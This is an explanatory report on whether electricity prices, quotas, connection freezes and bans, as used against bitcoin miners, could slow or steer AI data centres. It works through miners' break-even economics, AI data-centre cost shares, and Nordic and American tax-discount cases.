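# Electricity prices, quotas and mining bans as precedents for slowing or steering AI

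## Power-hungry computing and the controls governments hold over its electricity

Governments have long used electricity to attract industries or drive them away. Aluminium smelters were built beside hydroelectric dams because power there was cheap. Bitcoin miners, who run warehouses of specialised computers in return for digital coins, have moved from country to country in search of cheap power, and several governments have charged them more, cut their supply or outlawed them. AI data centres now use about as much electricity as Bitcoin mining, and some authorities have stopped approving new data centres.

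If energy policy could push out or shrink cryptocurrency mining, it might also determine where AI companies build, or slow them down. The comparison depends on how similar the two industries are, so it helps to start with how each uses electricity.

### What the machines do

The computers in a bitcoin mine make guesses at a numerical puzzle. About every ten minutes, a machine somewhere on the network finds a valid answer, and its owner adds the next block of transactions to the bitcoin ledger and collects new coins and fees. The network's total computing power is called its hash rate and is measured in exahashes per second (EH/s). One exahash is a billion billion guesses. Nearly all the electricity powers the guessing and the fans or pumps that remove the heat. The machines can't be used for anything else. A mine also has no local customers, so its owner can switch it off at short notice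 or truck the machines to another grid.

Companies use AI data centres to train models, which means repeatedly adjusting a program using an enormous body of data, and then to run the finished models for users, which engineers call inference. Training a leading model takes around 10²⁶ calculations, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). Each chip doing this work draws around 1,000 watts at full load, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing, power and money going into AI. A standard cabinet holds 72 of these chips and needs over 100 kilowatts, roughly ten times as much as a cabinet in an ordinary data centre (Epoch AI, *What you need to know about AI data centers*). The chips use only about 40% of a site's power, and memory, networking, power conversion and cooling use the rest.

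AI data centres, like bitcoin mines, do not need to be near the people they serve. A signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel from Texas to Tokyo, while a model may take ten seconds to write a long answer, so users barely notice the added delay. This matters for policy because developers can build where power is available.

### Megawatts and megawatt-hours

Power is the rate at which a device uses electricity at a given moment, measured in watts. Energy is the amount it uses over time, measured in watt-hours. In an example from *Measuring electricity*, a guide by the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), a 40-watt bulb left on for five hours uses 200 watt-hours. A thousand watts make a kilowatt (kW), a thousand kilowatts a megawatt (MW) and a thousand megawatts a gigawatt (GW). Countries' yearly consumption is usually measured in terawatt-hours (TWh), each equal to a million megawatt-hours.

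The average American household uses about 10,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, according to EIA's *Energy use in homes*. A 100 MW data centre running at full capacity all year uses 876,000 megawatt-hours, about as much as 83,000 such households. The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025), a news report on an International Energy Agency study, rounds the comparison to 100,000 households.

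Governments can restrict the power a site draws, measured in megawatts, or tax the energy it uses over time, measured in megawatt-hours. A connection agreement sets a maximum in megawatts because the lines and power plants must cope with the site's highest demand, and a government that refuses a connection withholds that power. The bill depends largely on megawatt-hours, so if a government adds a cent to the price of each kilowatt-hour, an idle site pays nothing extra.

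### How much electricity AI uses

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that running all the AI chips the major manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 GW. New York State's peak demand is about 31 GW, the Netherlands' 19 GW and New Zealand's 7 GW. Epoch counted chips from sales records, multiplied each type by its rated power, and multiplied the total by 2.5 to cover everything else in the building. The result is a measure of capacity that assumes every chip runs at full load at once, which never happens. It also leaves out smaller chipmakers and rests partly on extrapolated sales for the last quarter of 2025.

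Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) gives consumption figures from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. Data centres of every kind used 485 TWh in 2025, about 1.5% of the world's electricity, and AI-focused ones used 155 TWh of that, an average of about 18 GW over the year. This is roughly consistent with Epoch AI's 30 GW, which describes full load at the end of a year of rapid growth. Most of the electricity used for AI probably goes to inference rather than training. Training Grok 4, a large model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 0.31 TWh, or 0.2% of the 155 TWh.

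All these figures are rising quickly, though analysts disagree about how quickly. Consumption by AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025, compared with 17% for data centres as a whole, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Ostrovsky estimates that data-centre power requirements roughly double each year. Growth of between 50% and 100% would take the 30 GW to between 45 and 60 GW by the end of 2026. This is a rough extrapolation, but it shows how quickly the January figure goes out of date. TechRadar's *The new battle ground for scaling and protecting margins* reports a newer forecast from the research firm Gartner that AI will consume 175 TWh in 2026 and 258 TWh in 2027, by which point it would use more than all conventional data centres together.

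AI's demand for power is still rising even though chips are becoming more efficient. Leading chips do about 40% more computation per watt each year, but the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. This implies that the power needed for each quarter's new chips is growing by roughly 80% a year. Individual sites are growing too. Epoch AI (2026) expects the largest one it tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, to need about 2,263 MW for its computing hardware alone by the second quarter of 2028. Ostrovsky calculates that American AI data centres could demand 100 GW if the trend lasts to the end of the decade, compared with the 120 GW that all of American industry averaged in 2025.

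Cryptocurrency miners and AI companies used roughly equal amounts of electricity in 2025. Our World in Data puts cryptocurrency mining, most of which is bitcoin, at 150 to 200 TWh a year. The mining figure is less certain than the AI figure because nobody can meter a network whose members are scattered and often anonymous. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology* instead estimates demand by assuming that miners run only machines that earn more than their power costs. Preliminary Cambridge results, based largely on a survey of mining companies, show bitcoin's electricity use up 38%, as The Energy Mag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* reported in July 2026.

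### Who controls the supply

No single office decides whether a data centre gets electricity. The request for a connection goes to the utility, which sells the power and usually owns the local wires. If the load is large, perhaps tens of megawatts or more for a single customer, someone must study whether the grid can carry it before it is connected.

A regulator oversees each utility. In the United States this is a state commission, which approves new power plants and sets the rates that utilities must follow, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How the Electricity Grid Works*. The commission's name and duties differ from state to state. A utility that wants a special tariff for miners or data centres generally has to persuade the commission that the tariff is fair to everyone else.

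The grid operator keeps supply and demand equal from moment to moment. Resources for the Future's *Electricity 101* explains that too little power can cause blackouts and too much can damage equipment. The operator is the utility in some regions and an independent organisation that owns no lines or plants in others. When power runs short, the grid operator orders users to cut back.

An energy ministry sets national policy, but its powers vary widely between countries. Where the state owns the utility, a minister may be able to set the electricity price for a whole industry or order a disconnection. American federal officials have no general power over retail prices, which the states mostly regulate.

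The local authority, a county or city, controls land use and building permits. It has no say over electricity prices, but it can stop a project that already has a power contract. Its leverage is greatest before construction and mostly gone once the site opens, whereas the regulator can still change the rate and the grid operator can still cut the supply.

### The five instruments

These bodies have five main instruments: discounts, surcharges, limits on quantity (rationing and quotas), connection freezes and bans.

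| Instrument | How it works | Effect on existing sites | Effect on new sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount | A lower tariff, tax or grid fee for an industry or customer | Yes, if they qualify | Yes; these are usually the target |
| Surcharge | An extra charge per kilowatt-hour, or a higher tariff, for a named kind of user only | Yes | Yes, unless they stay away |
| Rationing | The grid operator cuts the power it supplies to users who already have a connection | Yes | Only once they are running |
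| Quota | An industry gets a fixed amount of power and none beyond it | Only if the industry already exceeds the limit or must reapply for its share | Yes, once the quota is full |
| Connection freeze | Authorities refuse to connect or permit new sites for a time, usually through a moratorium | No | Yes |
| Ban | The law forbids the activity | Yes, sometimes after a period of grace | Yes |

Discounts and surcharges leave the decision to the company, which can pay, leave or choose not to set up there at all. Its response depends on the share of its income that it spends on electricity, which differs sharply between miners and AI companies. The other instruments officially remove the choice, although illegal miners can keep operating where inspectors do not find them.

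A freeze on new applications is politically the gentlest way to refuse electricity, since nobody loses a running business. It also takes the longest to affect electricity demand, because the region keeps all its existing load and adds whatever it had already approved.

The categories overlap in places. The IEA recommends non-firm connections, which let a data centre join the grid sooner if it accepts cuts when power is short. This amounts to rationing agreed in advance, and a developer facing a long queue may welcome it.

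Surcharges, rationing, quotas and refused connections all work through the grid, which a data centre that generates its own power needs less or not at all. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas generation to serve data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. Authorities can control such sites only through a ban or by refusing permits for the building or its turbines.

### Three aims that are easy to confuse

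A government may use one of these instruments to get the industry off its own grid, for example because electricity is running short or because voters blame the industry for rising household bills. It may instead want to choose where the industry goes, perhaps to a region with spare hydropower, or to its own territory rather than a rival's. Or it may want less of the activity worldwide, to limit carbon emissions or, in the case of AI, to gain time for safety work.

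Reducing the load on a grid is the most modest of these aims and the easiest to verify, because the load can be measured. Steering an industry takes more, because a developer refused in one place can still choose where to go next. A government that wants to influence that choice has to make another location attractive and have some authority there. Developers look for large amounts of power, available land and quick permits, according to EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, and this search is already taking them into new states.

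Success in limiting computing's electricity use on one grid is poor evidence that the worldwide total can be reduced, partly because the jurisdictions are small. Data centres use more than 20% of Ireland's electricity and over a quarter of Virginia's, compared with 1.5% of the world's. Irish officials have good reason to act on so large a share. But all of Ireland uses less than a tenth as much electricity as the world's data centres, so closing every data centre in the country would cut their global electricity use by under 2%, even if none of the work moved abroad.

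Some of the restricted computing would move elsewhere instead of ending, which economists call leakage. Suppose a country hosts 30% of an industry's capacity and shuts all of it, and nine-tenths of that capacity reopens abroad within six months. The country's grid no longer carries any of the load, so its government can fairly call the shutdown a complete success, but worldwide capacity has fallen by 30% for up to six months and by only 3% permanently. An industry that doubles every year would make up that 3% in about sixteen days.

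The six months in that example are the relocation lag, the time between a shutdown in one place and equivalent capacity running elsewhere. The lag and the leakage are the numbers in each precedent that matter for a worldwide slowdown, and the host country's statistics contain neither. China's 2021 ban on bitcoin mining is the best-known case of machines restarting abroad. Bitcoin's design encourages this, because when some miners shut down, an automatic reset about every two weeks, called the difficulty adjustment, raises the earnings of those who remain.

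A restriction's local and worldwide effects differ less when one country hosts most of the industry. The United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022, by Epoch AI's count of chip imports, so a nationwide American restriction would affect most of the industry before any of it moved abroad. But states and counties hold most of the controls over retail electricity prices and building permits, and a developer refused in Virginia can still apply in Texas.

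## What a higher power price does to a miner and to an AI data centre

In early December 2026, a fairly modern bitcoin machine earned about six cents for each kilowatt-hour it used. A large AI data centre has to earn about $1.20 per kilowatt-hour to cover its costs, so a surcharge high enough to shut down a bitcoin mine would barely affect the data centre. Both figures come from simple calculations using public numbers.

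### The miner's break-even price

A miner who already owns a machine will normally keep it on for as long as the coins it earns are worth more than the electricity it uses. The break-even power price is the electricity price at which the two are equal. It depends on two quantities:

- h, the machine's revenue in dollars per day for each terahash per second (TH/s) of computing power. A terahash is a trillion guesses.
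- e, the energy the machine uses, in joules per terahash. One joule per second is one watt.

A machine that makes one terahash of guesses per second therefore draws e watts. Over 24 hours it uses 24e watt-hours, which is 24e/1000 kilowatt-hours, and it earns h dollars. Dividing the revenue by the electricity gives the break-even price in dollars per kilowatt-hour:

p* = 1000h / (24e)

A machine's size doesn't change how much it earns per kilowatt-hour, because a machine ten times as large earns ten times as much and draws ten times the power.

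If h = 0.05 and e = 20, the formula gives 50/480, or about 10.4 cents per kilowatt-hour. A miner who pays six cents makes money on that machine, and one who pays twelve should switch it off.

Miners usually quote revenue per petahash per second (PH/s), a unit a thousand times larger, and call it the hashprice. So h = 0.05 means a hashprice of $50 a day. That was realistic in the third quarter of 2025, when the average was about $55, according to The Energy Mag's *Bitcoin Mining Q3 Look-Back and 2026 Outlook* (2025). It is far too high for late 2026. *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20* (Belov, 2026) reported $19.04 on 6 December, about 27% below a record low set a week earlier.

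Belov compared two machines from the manufacturer Bitmain. The S21 XP runs at 270 TH/s and draws 3,645 watts, which works out at 13.5 joules per terahash. The older S19K Pro runs at 120 TH/s on 2,760 watts, or 23 joules per terahash. The formula gives these break-even prices, in cents per kilowatt-hour:

| Machine | Joules per terahash | Hashprice $50 | Hashprice $25.70 (30 November 2026) | Hashprice $19.04 (6 December 2026) |
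|---|---|---|---|---|
| S21 XP | 13.5 | 15.43 | 7.93 | 5.88 |
| Example machine | 20 | 10.42 | 5.35 | 3.97 |
| S19K Pro | 23 | 9.06 | 4.66 | 3.45 |

At the December hashprice and a power price of five cents per kilowatt-hour, the S21 XP earns $5.14 a day and uses $4.37 of electricity, for a profit of 77 cents. A one-cent surcharge would add 87 cents a day to the power bill and turn that profit into a loss. The S19K Pro already loses about a dollar a day at five cents, so its owner has reason to switch it off even without a surcharge.

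At a hashprice of $50, though, the same S21 XP would take in $13.50 a day, and a surcharge would have to exceed ten cents to stop it. Because the effect depends on the bitcoin price, a government that adds a cent or two to miners' power price can't know in advance whether it will close the mines or only collect revenue from them.

The real thresholds are a little lower than those in the table, because the calculation leaves out repairs, extra cooling and the fees charged by the pools through which miners share their winnings. If cooling increased electricity use by 5%, the S21 XP's December threshold would fall from 5.9 to 5.6 cents.

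The formula also leaves out the price of the machine. An owner deciding whether to keep an existing machine running can ignore that price because the money is already spent, but a buyer needs to earn much more to justify a new one. The Energy Mag put publicly traded miners' median full cost at about $44.80 per PH/s per day, based on their accounts for the third quarter of 2025. In November of that year, with the hashprice below $35, a new machine needed more than 1,200 days to pay for itself. A surcharge well below the level that would shut a mine down can therefore still stop it from expanding.

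The full-cost figure also gives a rough estimate of electricity's share of a miner's costs. If a typical company ran machines at 20 joules per terahash and paid five cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost $24 per PH/s per day, a little over half of the $44.80 full cost.

### Why total mining depends on the bitcoin price

No miner controls h. CoinLab's *Bitcoin hashprice explained* gives the formula that mining calculators use:

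hashprice = (new coins per block + fees per block) × blocks per day × bitcoin price ÷ network hash rate

A miner who finds a block receives 3.125 new bitcoins, plus fees that add less than 1%. At 144 blocks a day, the whole network earns about 453 bitcoins a day, however many machines are running. In late November 2026 the network's computing power was roughly 1,039 EH/s, so each PH/s earned about 0.000436 bitcoins a day. At the 30 November price of $58,918 per bitcoin, that was worth about $25.70.

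The drop to $19.04 in the following week came almost entirely from the fall in Bitcoin's price. Bitcoin traded at $43,230 on 5 December after losing more than a tenth of its value in 24 hours, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin and Major Crypto Assets Extend Dec. 5 Market Sell-Off* (2026). Multiplying that price by 0.000436 gives $18.85.

Because the number of coins is fixed, the network's revenue sets a ceiling on its electricity use. In *Recent Developments in Blockchain Technology and their Impact on Energy Consumption*, Sedlmeir, Buhl and colleagues (2021) calculated this ceiling by dividing the value of all mining rewards by the price of power. For early 2020, with bitcoin just under $10,000 and power at five cents a kilowatt-hour, they got about 120 TWh a year. The same calculation with bitcoin's price on 5 December 2026 gives about 143 TWh. More efficient machines don't lower the ceiling,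 because competition leads miners to spend the savings on more guesses.

A higher power price lowers miners' total electricity use. If every miner in the world paid ten cents instead of five, their use would fall from 143 TWh to about 71. A surcharge in one country would not have the same effect, because it leaves the worldwide reward unchanged and affects only who collects it.

Bitcoin's rules have provided something close to a worldwide test of a higher power price. About every four years they halve the number of new coins per block, which halves h if nothing else changes. For a miner deciding whether to keep a machine on, that is the same as a doubling of the power price. Sedlmeir and colleagues found that the hash rate fell sharply after the halving of May 2020 but was climbing again a week later, although the bitcoin price had not risen to match. This was partly because transaction fees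 jumped to as much as 20% of miners' income. Even so, the quick recovery suggests that many miners had been earning comfortably more than their power bills, so halving their revenue cut their profits without making them switch off.

### The difficulty adjustment

Every guess produces a large number, and the guess wins if that number falls below a limit. A lower limit means fewer winning guesses, so the puzzle is harder. Bitcoin's software adjusts the limit every 2,016 blocks, which should take 14 days at ten minutes a block. It sets the new difficulty by multiplying the old one by 14 days and dividing by the time the blocks actually took.

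Between 29 October and 14 November 2026, bitcoin fell from about $81,000 to $64,000. CoinLab's *Bitcoin mining difficulty falls 9.13% to 134.8 trillion* (2026) reported that miners were switching off hardware. The period's 2,016 blocks took 15.4 days, so the software cut the difficulty by 9.13%, which raised the coins each remaining machine could expect by about 10%. These figures come from BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026).

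The next 2,016 blocks took 13.0 days. Average hash rate had risen from 965 to 1,038 EH/s even though bitcoin's price was still falling, so the difficulty went up by 7.61% and pay per PH/s fell by 7.08%. Luck in finding blocks typically changes the length of a period by only about 2%, so most of the movement must have come from machines being switched off and on again. The higher pay after the first adjustment probably brought some of them back.

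The same rule determines what happens after a ban. Suppose the network runs at 1,000 EH/s, and a country with 300 EH/s of that enforces a mining ban overnight.

1. The remaining 700 EH/s keep guessing at the old difficulty. Blocks now arrive every 14.3 minutes on average, and the network earns 315 new coins a day instead of 450. Each surviving machine earns what it did before, because its odds have not changed.
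2. If the ban starts at the beginning of a period, the 2,016 blocks take 20 days. The software then cuts the difficulty by 30%. (A ban that starts halfway through a period has its full effect one adjustment later.)
3. Blocks return to one every ten minutes. The 450 coins a day now go to 700 EH/s, so each surviving machine earns 43% more.
4. Every machine's break-even price rises by the same 43%. On the December figures, the S19K Pro's goes from 3.45 to 4.93 cents. An owner who pays 4.5 cents and had left the machine in a cupboard can profitably plug it in.
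5. Each added machine increases the hash rate, and later adjustments bring the pay back down. Expansion stops when the last machine to join only just makes money.

In general, if a share s of the network disappears, the remaining miners' earnings rise by s/(1−s). Losing a tenth of the network raises them by 11%, and losing half doubles them. In the 30% example, miners outside the country collect an extra 135 new coins a day, worth about $5.8 million at the price of 5 December. In effect, the ban subsidises expansion by miners elsewhere until they have replaced the capacity the country shut down.

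Ibañez, Ladda and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* and conclude that the hash rate should eventually return to its old level. They point out that miners don't have to wait for new machines, because the banned ones are idle and easy to ship. If the machines move from a country with clean power to one that burns more coal, the ban can raise worldwide emissions.

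Their conclusion depends on the assumption that the ban does no lasting damage to the bitcoin price. Bitcoin's difficulty peaked in late October 2025 and had not regained that level 374 days later, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Sets a Record 374-Day Gap Below Its Peak* (2026). The gap after China's 2021 ban, the best-known one, lasted 253 days, so a period of poor prices held the network down for longer than that ban did. A ban that frightened investors into selling their coins could shrink mining everywhere, but the cause would be the lower coin price, not the electricity policy alone.

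### The power bill of an AI data centre

Epoch AI has modelled the yearly cost of a typical American AI data centre with 1 GW of computing equipment. The owner is a hyperscaler, meaning one of the very large technology companies that run their own data centres. The power bill takes four inputs:

- The computing equipment can draw up to 1 million kilowatts.
- For each watt the equipment uses, the building as a whole uses 1.14 watts. The difference goes mainly to cooling and to losses in power conversion.
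- Average use is 71% of the maximum.
- Electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, an average of 2024 industrial prices weighted towards states with many data centre projects.

The site uses about 7.09 billion kilowatt-hours a year (1,000,000 × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours). At 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs about $590 million.

The site costs $8.5 billion a year, of which electricity is $590 million, or 7%. Most of the rest is hardware. Epoch AI spreads the purchase price of equipment and buildings over their working lives and adds the cost of the money tied up in them. This comes to 24 cents a year for each dollar spent on servers and networking, and 13 cents for each dollar spent on buildings. The total also includes labour, maintenance, land, water and taxes.

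If the power price doubled, the data centre's total costs would rise by about 7%. Each cent of surcharge per kilowatt-hour adds $71 million a year, or 0.8%, to those costs. The same one-cent surcharge is enough to make the S21 XP mining machine unprofitable to run in December 2026. To raise the data centre's costs by half, a government would have to add a surcharge of 60 cents per kilowatt-hour to the 8.34-cent price, or $4.25 billion a year.

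Dividing the total cost by the electricity used gives the $1.20 per kilowatt-hour mentioned at the start. A data centre that breaks even therefore takes in $1.20 for each kilowatt-hour, about twenty times as much as the S21 XP.

AI also has no counterpart to the difficulty adjustment, which automatically shifts a closed mine's income to the remaining miners within a few weeks. When an AI data centre closes, some of its customers may go to rival firms, and the rent on chips elsewhere may rise a little.

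### Testing the 7% figure

The result depends heavily on how long the chips last. A short life spreads the purchase price over fewer years, which makes the hardware more expensive per year and electricity a smaller part of the total. Epoch AI gives totals for lifespans of three and seven years. The rest of this table follows from them and from the inputs above:

| Assumption | Total yearly cost | Electricity's share | Surcharge that adds 50% to costs |
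|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's main case | $8.5 billion | 7.0% | 60 cents per kWh |
| Equipment lasts three years | $13 billion | 4.5% | 92 cents |
| Equipment lasts seven years | $7 billion | 8.4% | 49 cents |
| Main case, but at full load all year | $8.7 billion | 9.5% | 44 cents |

None of these changes raises electricity above a tenth of the total, but a location with expensive power could. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, with everything else as in the main case, the share would be about 15%, still far below a bitcoin miner's.

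The calculation applies to a company deciding whether to build. Once the chips are installed, the money for them is already spent, and their owner, like a miner, has to decide whether current income covers running costs. A leading chip, together with its share of the memory, networking and cooling, uses about 2.5 kilowatts at full load. At 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs 21 cents an hour. Doubling the electricity price raises the cost to 42 cents, and the 60-cent surcharge raises it to $1.71. If an older chip that used as much power rented for a dollar an hour, its owner would keep running it at the doubled price but switch it off under the surcharge.

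Surcharges would thus lead operators to shut down old chips before new ones, and idle chips before busy ones, since an idle chip uses some electricity and earns nothing. Any drop in AI computing might not last, because newer chips do more work per watt and expensive electricity encourages operators to replace old chips sooner.

Cloud firms that own chips and rent them to AI developers may be much less able than a hyperscaler to absorb a higher power price, because their profit margins are thin. This is despite electricity often being a smaller share of their costs, since they often pay more to borrow than the largest technology companies do, which raises their hardware costs. If one of them ran the model site at a profit of 10% of revenue, it would make about $940 million a year, and a doubled power price would take $590 million of that. If its margin were below 6.5% before the increase,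 it would make a loss. It could pass the cost on to its customers if all its competitors paid the surcharge too, but if the surcharge were local, firms in the next state could undercut it. A moderate local surcharge could therefore plausibly push such a firm's next project across a border, even though it would barely affect the cost of AI overall.

Epoch AI also assumes that all the electricity comes from the grid. A company that generates its own would probably spend more on the site, and its energy might cost more or less than the grid's. It would also avoid surcharges on grid power. This limits how high a surcharge can usefully go, because companies have a reason to build turbines once grid power costs more than on-site power. They can do so quickly. Ostrovsky cites a 140 MW data centre that xAI brought online in 122 days using gas turbines. The 1 GW site would need about eight times as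 much power, and turbines require fuel and usually permits, so not every company could easily do the same. A government could remove this way of avoiding the surcharge by taxing all the electricity a data centre uses, including what it generates itself.

### What AI companies have been willing to pay

The largest technology companies have behaved as if the price of power were a minor concern. In February 2026 several of them were preparing to sign a pledge at the White House that households would not pay for the data centres' electricity. Axios' *When (any) price is right* explained the offer by saying that it isn't that much money to these companies. A pledge is weak evidence of how much they would pay, and they had political reasons to make one while voters were blaming them for rising bills. Axios also quotes an estimate from the consultancy McKinsey that power makes up at most 7.6% of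 data centres' capital spending. This does not confirm Epoch AI's similar figure of 7%, which is a share of yearly costs.

Deals over mining sites are better evidence, because money has been paid or is due under contract. A mine already has land and a large grid connection, which AI developers are short of. In July 2026 the investment firm VanEck (2026), which has exposure to bitcoin, reported that inefficient mining machines were at or below break-even while mining companies' terms for AI deals were improving. It singled out TeraWulf's lease with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and a $6.6 billion deal by another miner, CleanSpark. These companies can earn more from the same connection by housing AI chips than by mining, as one would expect if AI brings in twenty times as much per kilowatt-hour. The miner gains much less than that ratio suggests, however, because some of the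 income has to pay for new buildings and cooling.

AI companies have also worked hard to get more power. The Information reported that OpenAI has searched for sites from Wisconsin to Michigan because of power limits at its existing ones. The power capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Ostrovsky says companies turned to generating power on site because grid connections were the bottleneck. Whether a lack of power limits the growth of AI is disputed, but the companies are plainly more worried about getting enough power soon than about its price.

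In Epoch AI's model, the 1 GW site costs about $7.9 billion a year apart from electricity, or $660 million a month. If the building is finished and full of chips but has no power, nearly all of that money is wasted. A one-month delay then costs more than a doubled power price would add in a year. Developers try to avoid this by timing their chip deliveries, and some costs, such as maintenance, would be lower at an idle site. But even a developer with no chips on hand loses income during the delay and may lose customers to a competitor that opens first.

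The power price can determine whether a bitcoin mine runs at all, particularly when bitcoin's price is low. An ordinary increase in the power price would leave most AI data centres running and most planned ones still worth building. A government can influence AI companies more by controlling how many megawatts they get, and when, than by raising the price.

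## Cheap power as a way to attract industry

Selling electricity at a discount makes most sense where the power would otherwise go to waste. Suppose the lines from a remote hydroelectric dam to the cities are already full. In the rainy season the operator has to let water bypass the turbines, because nobody nearby can use the electricity. Generating more would cost almost nothing, so nearly any price is worth accepting. A customer that set up beside the dam and drew 100 MW for five months at three cents per kilowatt-hour would bring in about $10.8 million.

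Governments can also offer a discount by waiving tax on a customer's electricity or equipment. This is riskier, because the government gives up revenue for nothing if the customer would have come anyway, and the customer competes with everyone else for power if it later becomes scarce.

### Bitcoin miners and China's surplus power

Several regions of China had more power than they could export. Sichuan, in the southwest, had built dams faster than the transmission lines to carry their power. Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia, in the north, had large coal plants and wind farms far from the coastal cities. Local officials and plant owners were glad to find a buyer. In 2017 a large cryptocurrency mine at Ordos in Inner Mongolia paid about four cents per kilowatt-hour, after a 30% discount from the local government. Sichuan later set up zones for industries that would use its surplus hydropower, and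 miners moved into them.

In April 2020, during Sichuan's dry season, Xinjiang had about 36% of the world's hash rate, Sichuan 10% and Inner Mongolia 8%, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. When the rains came, miners trucked their machines south, and in autumn they took them back. In Cambridge's data, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from about 15% in the dry months to about 60% at the height of the wet season, while Xinjiang's fell from about 55% to 10%.

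A typical mining machine of the time drew around 3 kW, so power that was one cent cheaper per kilowatt-hour saved its owner only about $108 over five months. Miners moved twice a year for such sums, which shows how strongly cheap power attracts them and how little holds them in place. The moves ended when China banned mining nationwide in 2021.

### The Nordic tax discounts

Sweden, Norway and Finland all cut their electricity taxes for data centres to almost nothing, and all three later restored the ordinary rate.

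In January 2017, Sweden cut the electricity tax for data centres from 32.5 öre per kilowatt-hour, or about three euro cents, to half an öre. The tax had been roughly as large as the wholesale price of power, so the cut lowered a data centre's electricity cost from about six euro cents per kilowatt-hour to three, according to *Assessing the welfare effects of electricity tax exemptions in general equilibrium* (Johansson, Kriström and Falck, 2023). Amazon opened data centres in Sweden in 2018 and Microsoft in 2021. *Bygg Sverige starkt* (2026), a report by the Swedish technology industry association TechSverige, credits the tax cut with attracting both companies and Meta, Facebook's owner. But Facebook had been in the northern city of Luleå since 2013, four years before the tax cut.

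The Swedish National Audit Office's *Poorly prepared initiative on reduced energy tax for data centres* (2022) found that 80 companies had used the tax discount, compared with a forecast of 235, and that most of the money had gone to a few large ones. The state had given up more than 1.3 billion kronor by 2021 without evaluating the results. The government ended the discount on 1 July 2023, citing the high power prices that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the electricity that other industries would need to replace fossil fuels.

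Large investments in Sweden continued. In June 2024 Microsoft announced $3.2 billion for the country, its largest infrastructure investment there, including 20,000 AI chips for its three existing sites (Fortune, 2024). A year later the investment firm Brookfield (2025) announced up to 95 billion kronor, about $10 billion, centred on a site it planned to expand from 300 to 750 MW. Sweden may still have lost projects to its neighbours. Computer Weekly's *Finland government tax proposal worries datacentre investors* says that withdrawing the discount shifted new Nordic building to Finland, and TechSverige wants it restored.

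Norway introduced its electricity tax discount in 2016 for data centres above 5 MW and lowered the threshold to 0.5 MW a year later. By 2018 a qualifying site paid 0.48 øre in tax per kilowatt-hour instead of 16.58, according to CoinDesk's *Norway Ends Power Tax Subsidy for Bitcoin Miners*. Bitcoin miners qualified too. Parliament voted to exclude them but reversed the decision in 2020, after objections that the rule would be hard to apply and might count as illegal state aid. Power then became scarcer, and in 2023 the government ended the discount for all data centres to stop subsidising the miners. This history comes from a letter by the finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, attached to Stortinget's *Innst. 183 S (2025–2026)* (2026), a parliamentary committee report.

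Developers have remained interested in Norway since the discount ended. Google broke ground on a 240 MW site there in February 2024, about a year later. Norway had 501 MW of data centres installed at the end of 2023, according to Computer Weekly's *Norway’s datacentre builders focus on energy efficiency*. The grid operator has since reserved 2,691 MW for new ones, and projects needing another 4,390 MW are waiting, according to the Norwegian Government's *A data centre industry for a greener future*. Many of these may never be built, since joining the queue commits a developer to far less than building does.

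Finland, which had offered a discount since 2014, kept it longest. In 2025 the government proposed raising the tax from 0.05 to 2.24 euro cents per kilowatt-hour. The increase was expected to bring in €47 million a year, according to Eduskunta's *Betänkande FiUB 28/2025 rd* (2025), a parliamentary report. The trading company XTX Markets said it was reconsidering a €1 billion data centre. The higher rate took effect in July 2026. The government had planned a replacement scheme costing about €30 million a year, but dropped it on 1 September. According to Xinhua's *Finland drops planned financial support for data centers* (2026), the finance minister, Riikka Purra, said Finland's appeal to investors did not depend on tax subsidies.

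Eight days later Google announced at least €13 billion of spending in Finland over 2027 and 2028, including three new data centres, its largest single investment in Europe, according to Digi.no's *Google investerer 140 milliarder i datasentre i Finland* (2026). Google must have planned most of this while it still expected some compensation. But the whole scheme would have cost €30 million a year across all qualifying companies, while Google alone plans to spend an average of €6.5 billion a year. Finnish data-centre capacity is still forecast to grow from about 450 MW to between 1,953 and 3,368 MW by 2030, according to Helsinki Times' *Data centres set to consume nearly a fifth of Finland's electricity by 2030* (October 2026).

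### American sales-tax exemptions

Most American states that want to attract data centres waive the sales tax on equipment instead of cutting the price of power. This can be worth more to an AI company, because chips cost much more than electricity. The table applies each discount to Epoch AI's model of a 1 GW site, which costs $8.5 billion a year to own and run, including an assumed $6 billion for servers and networking. Exchange rates are approximate.

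| Discount | Value per year | Share of total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden's electricity tax, at the 2025 rate | $325 million | 3.8% |
| Finland's electricity tax, at the 2026 rate | $180 million | 2.1% |
| Norway's electricity tax, at the 2026 rate | $50 million | 0.6% |
| A 6% sales tax on equipment, as in northern Virginia | $360 million | 4.2% |

None of these would decide whether a profitable data centre gets built, but any of the larger ones could settle the choice between two otherwise equally good sites.

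Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, has exempted their equipment from sales tax since 2010. To qualify, a company generally has to invest $150 million and create 50 jobs. The exemption cost at least $2.7 billion between the 2015 and 2024 fiscal years, according to Axios' *Watchdog* (2025), reporting on a review by the legislature's audit commission, JLARC. The true figure is probably higher because the state changed how it kept records. Good Jobs First, a group that tracks business subsidies, found in 2025 that at least ten states were each losing more than $100 million a year to such exemptions.

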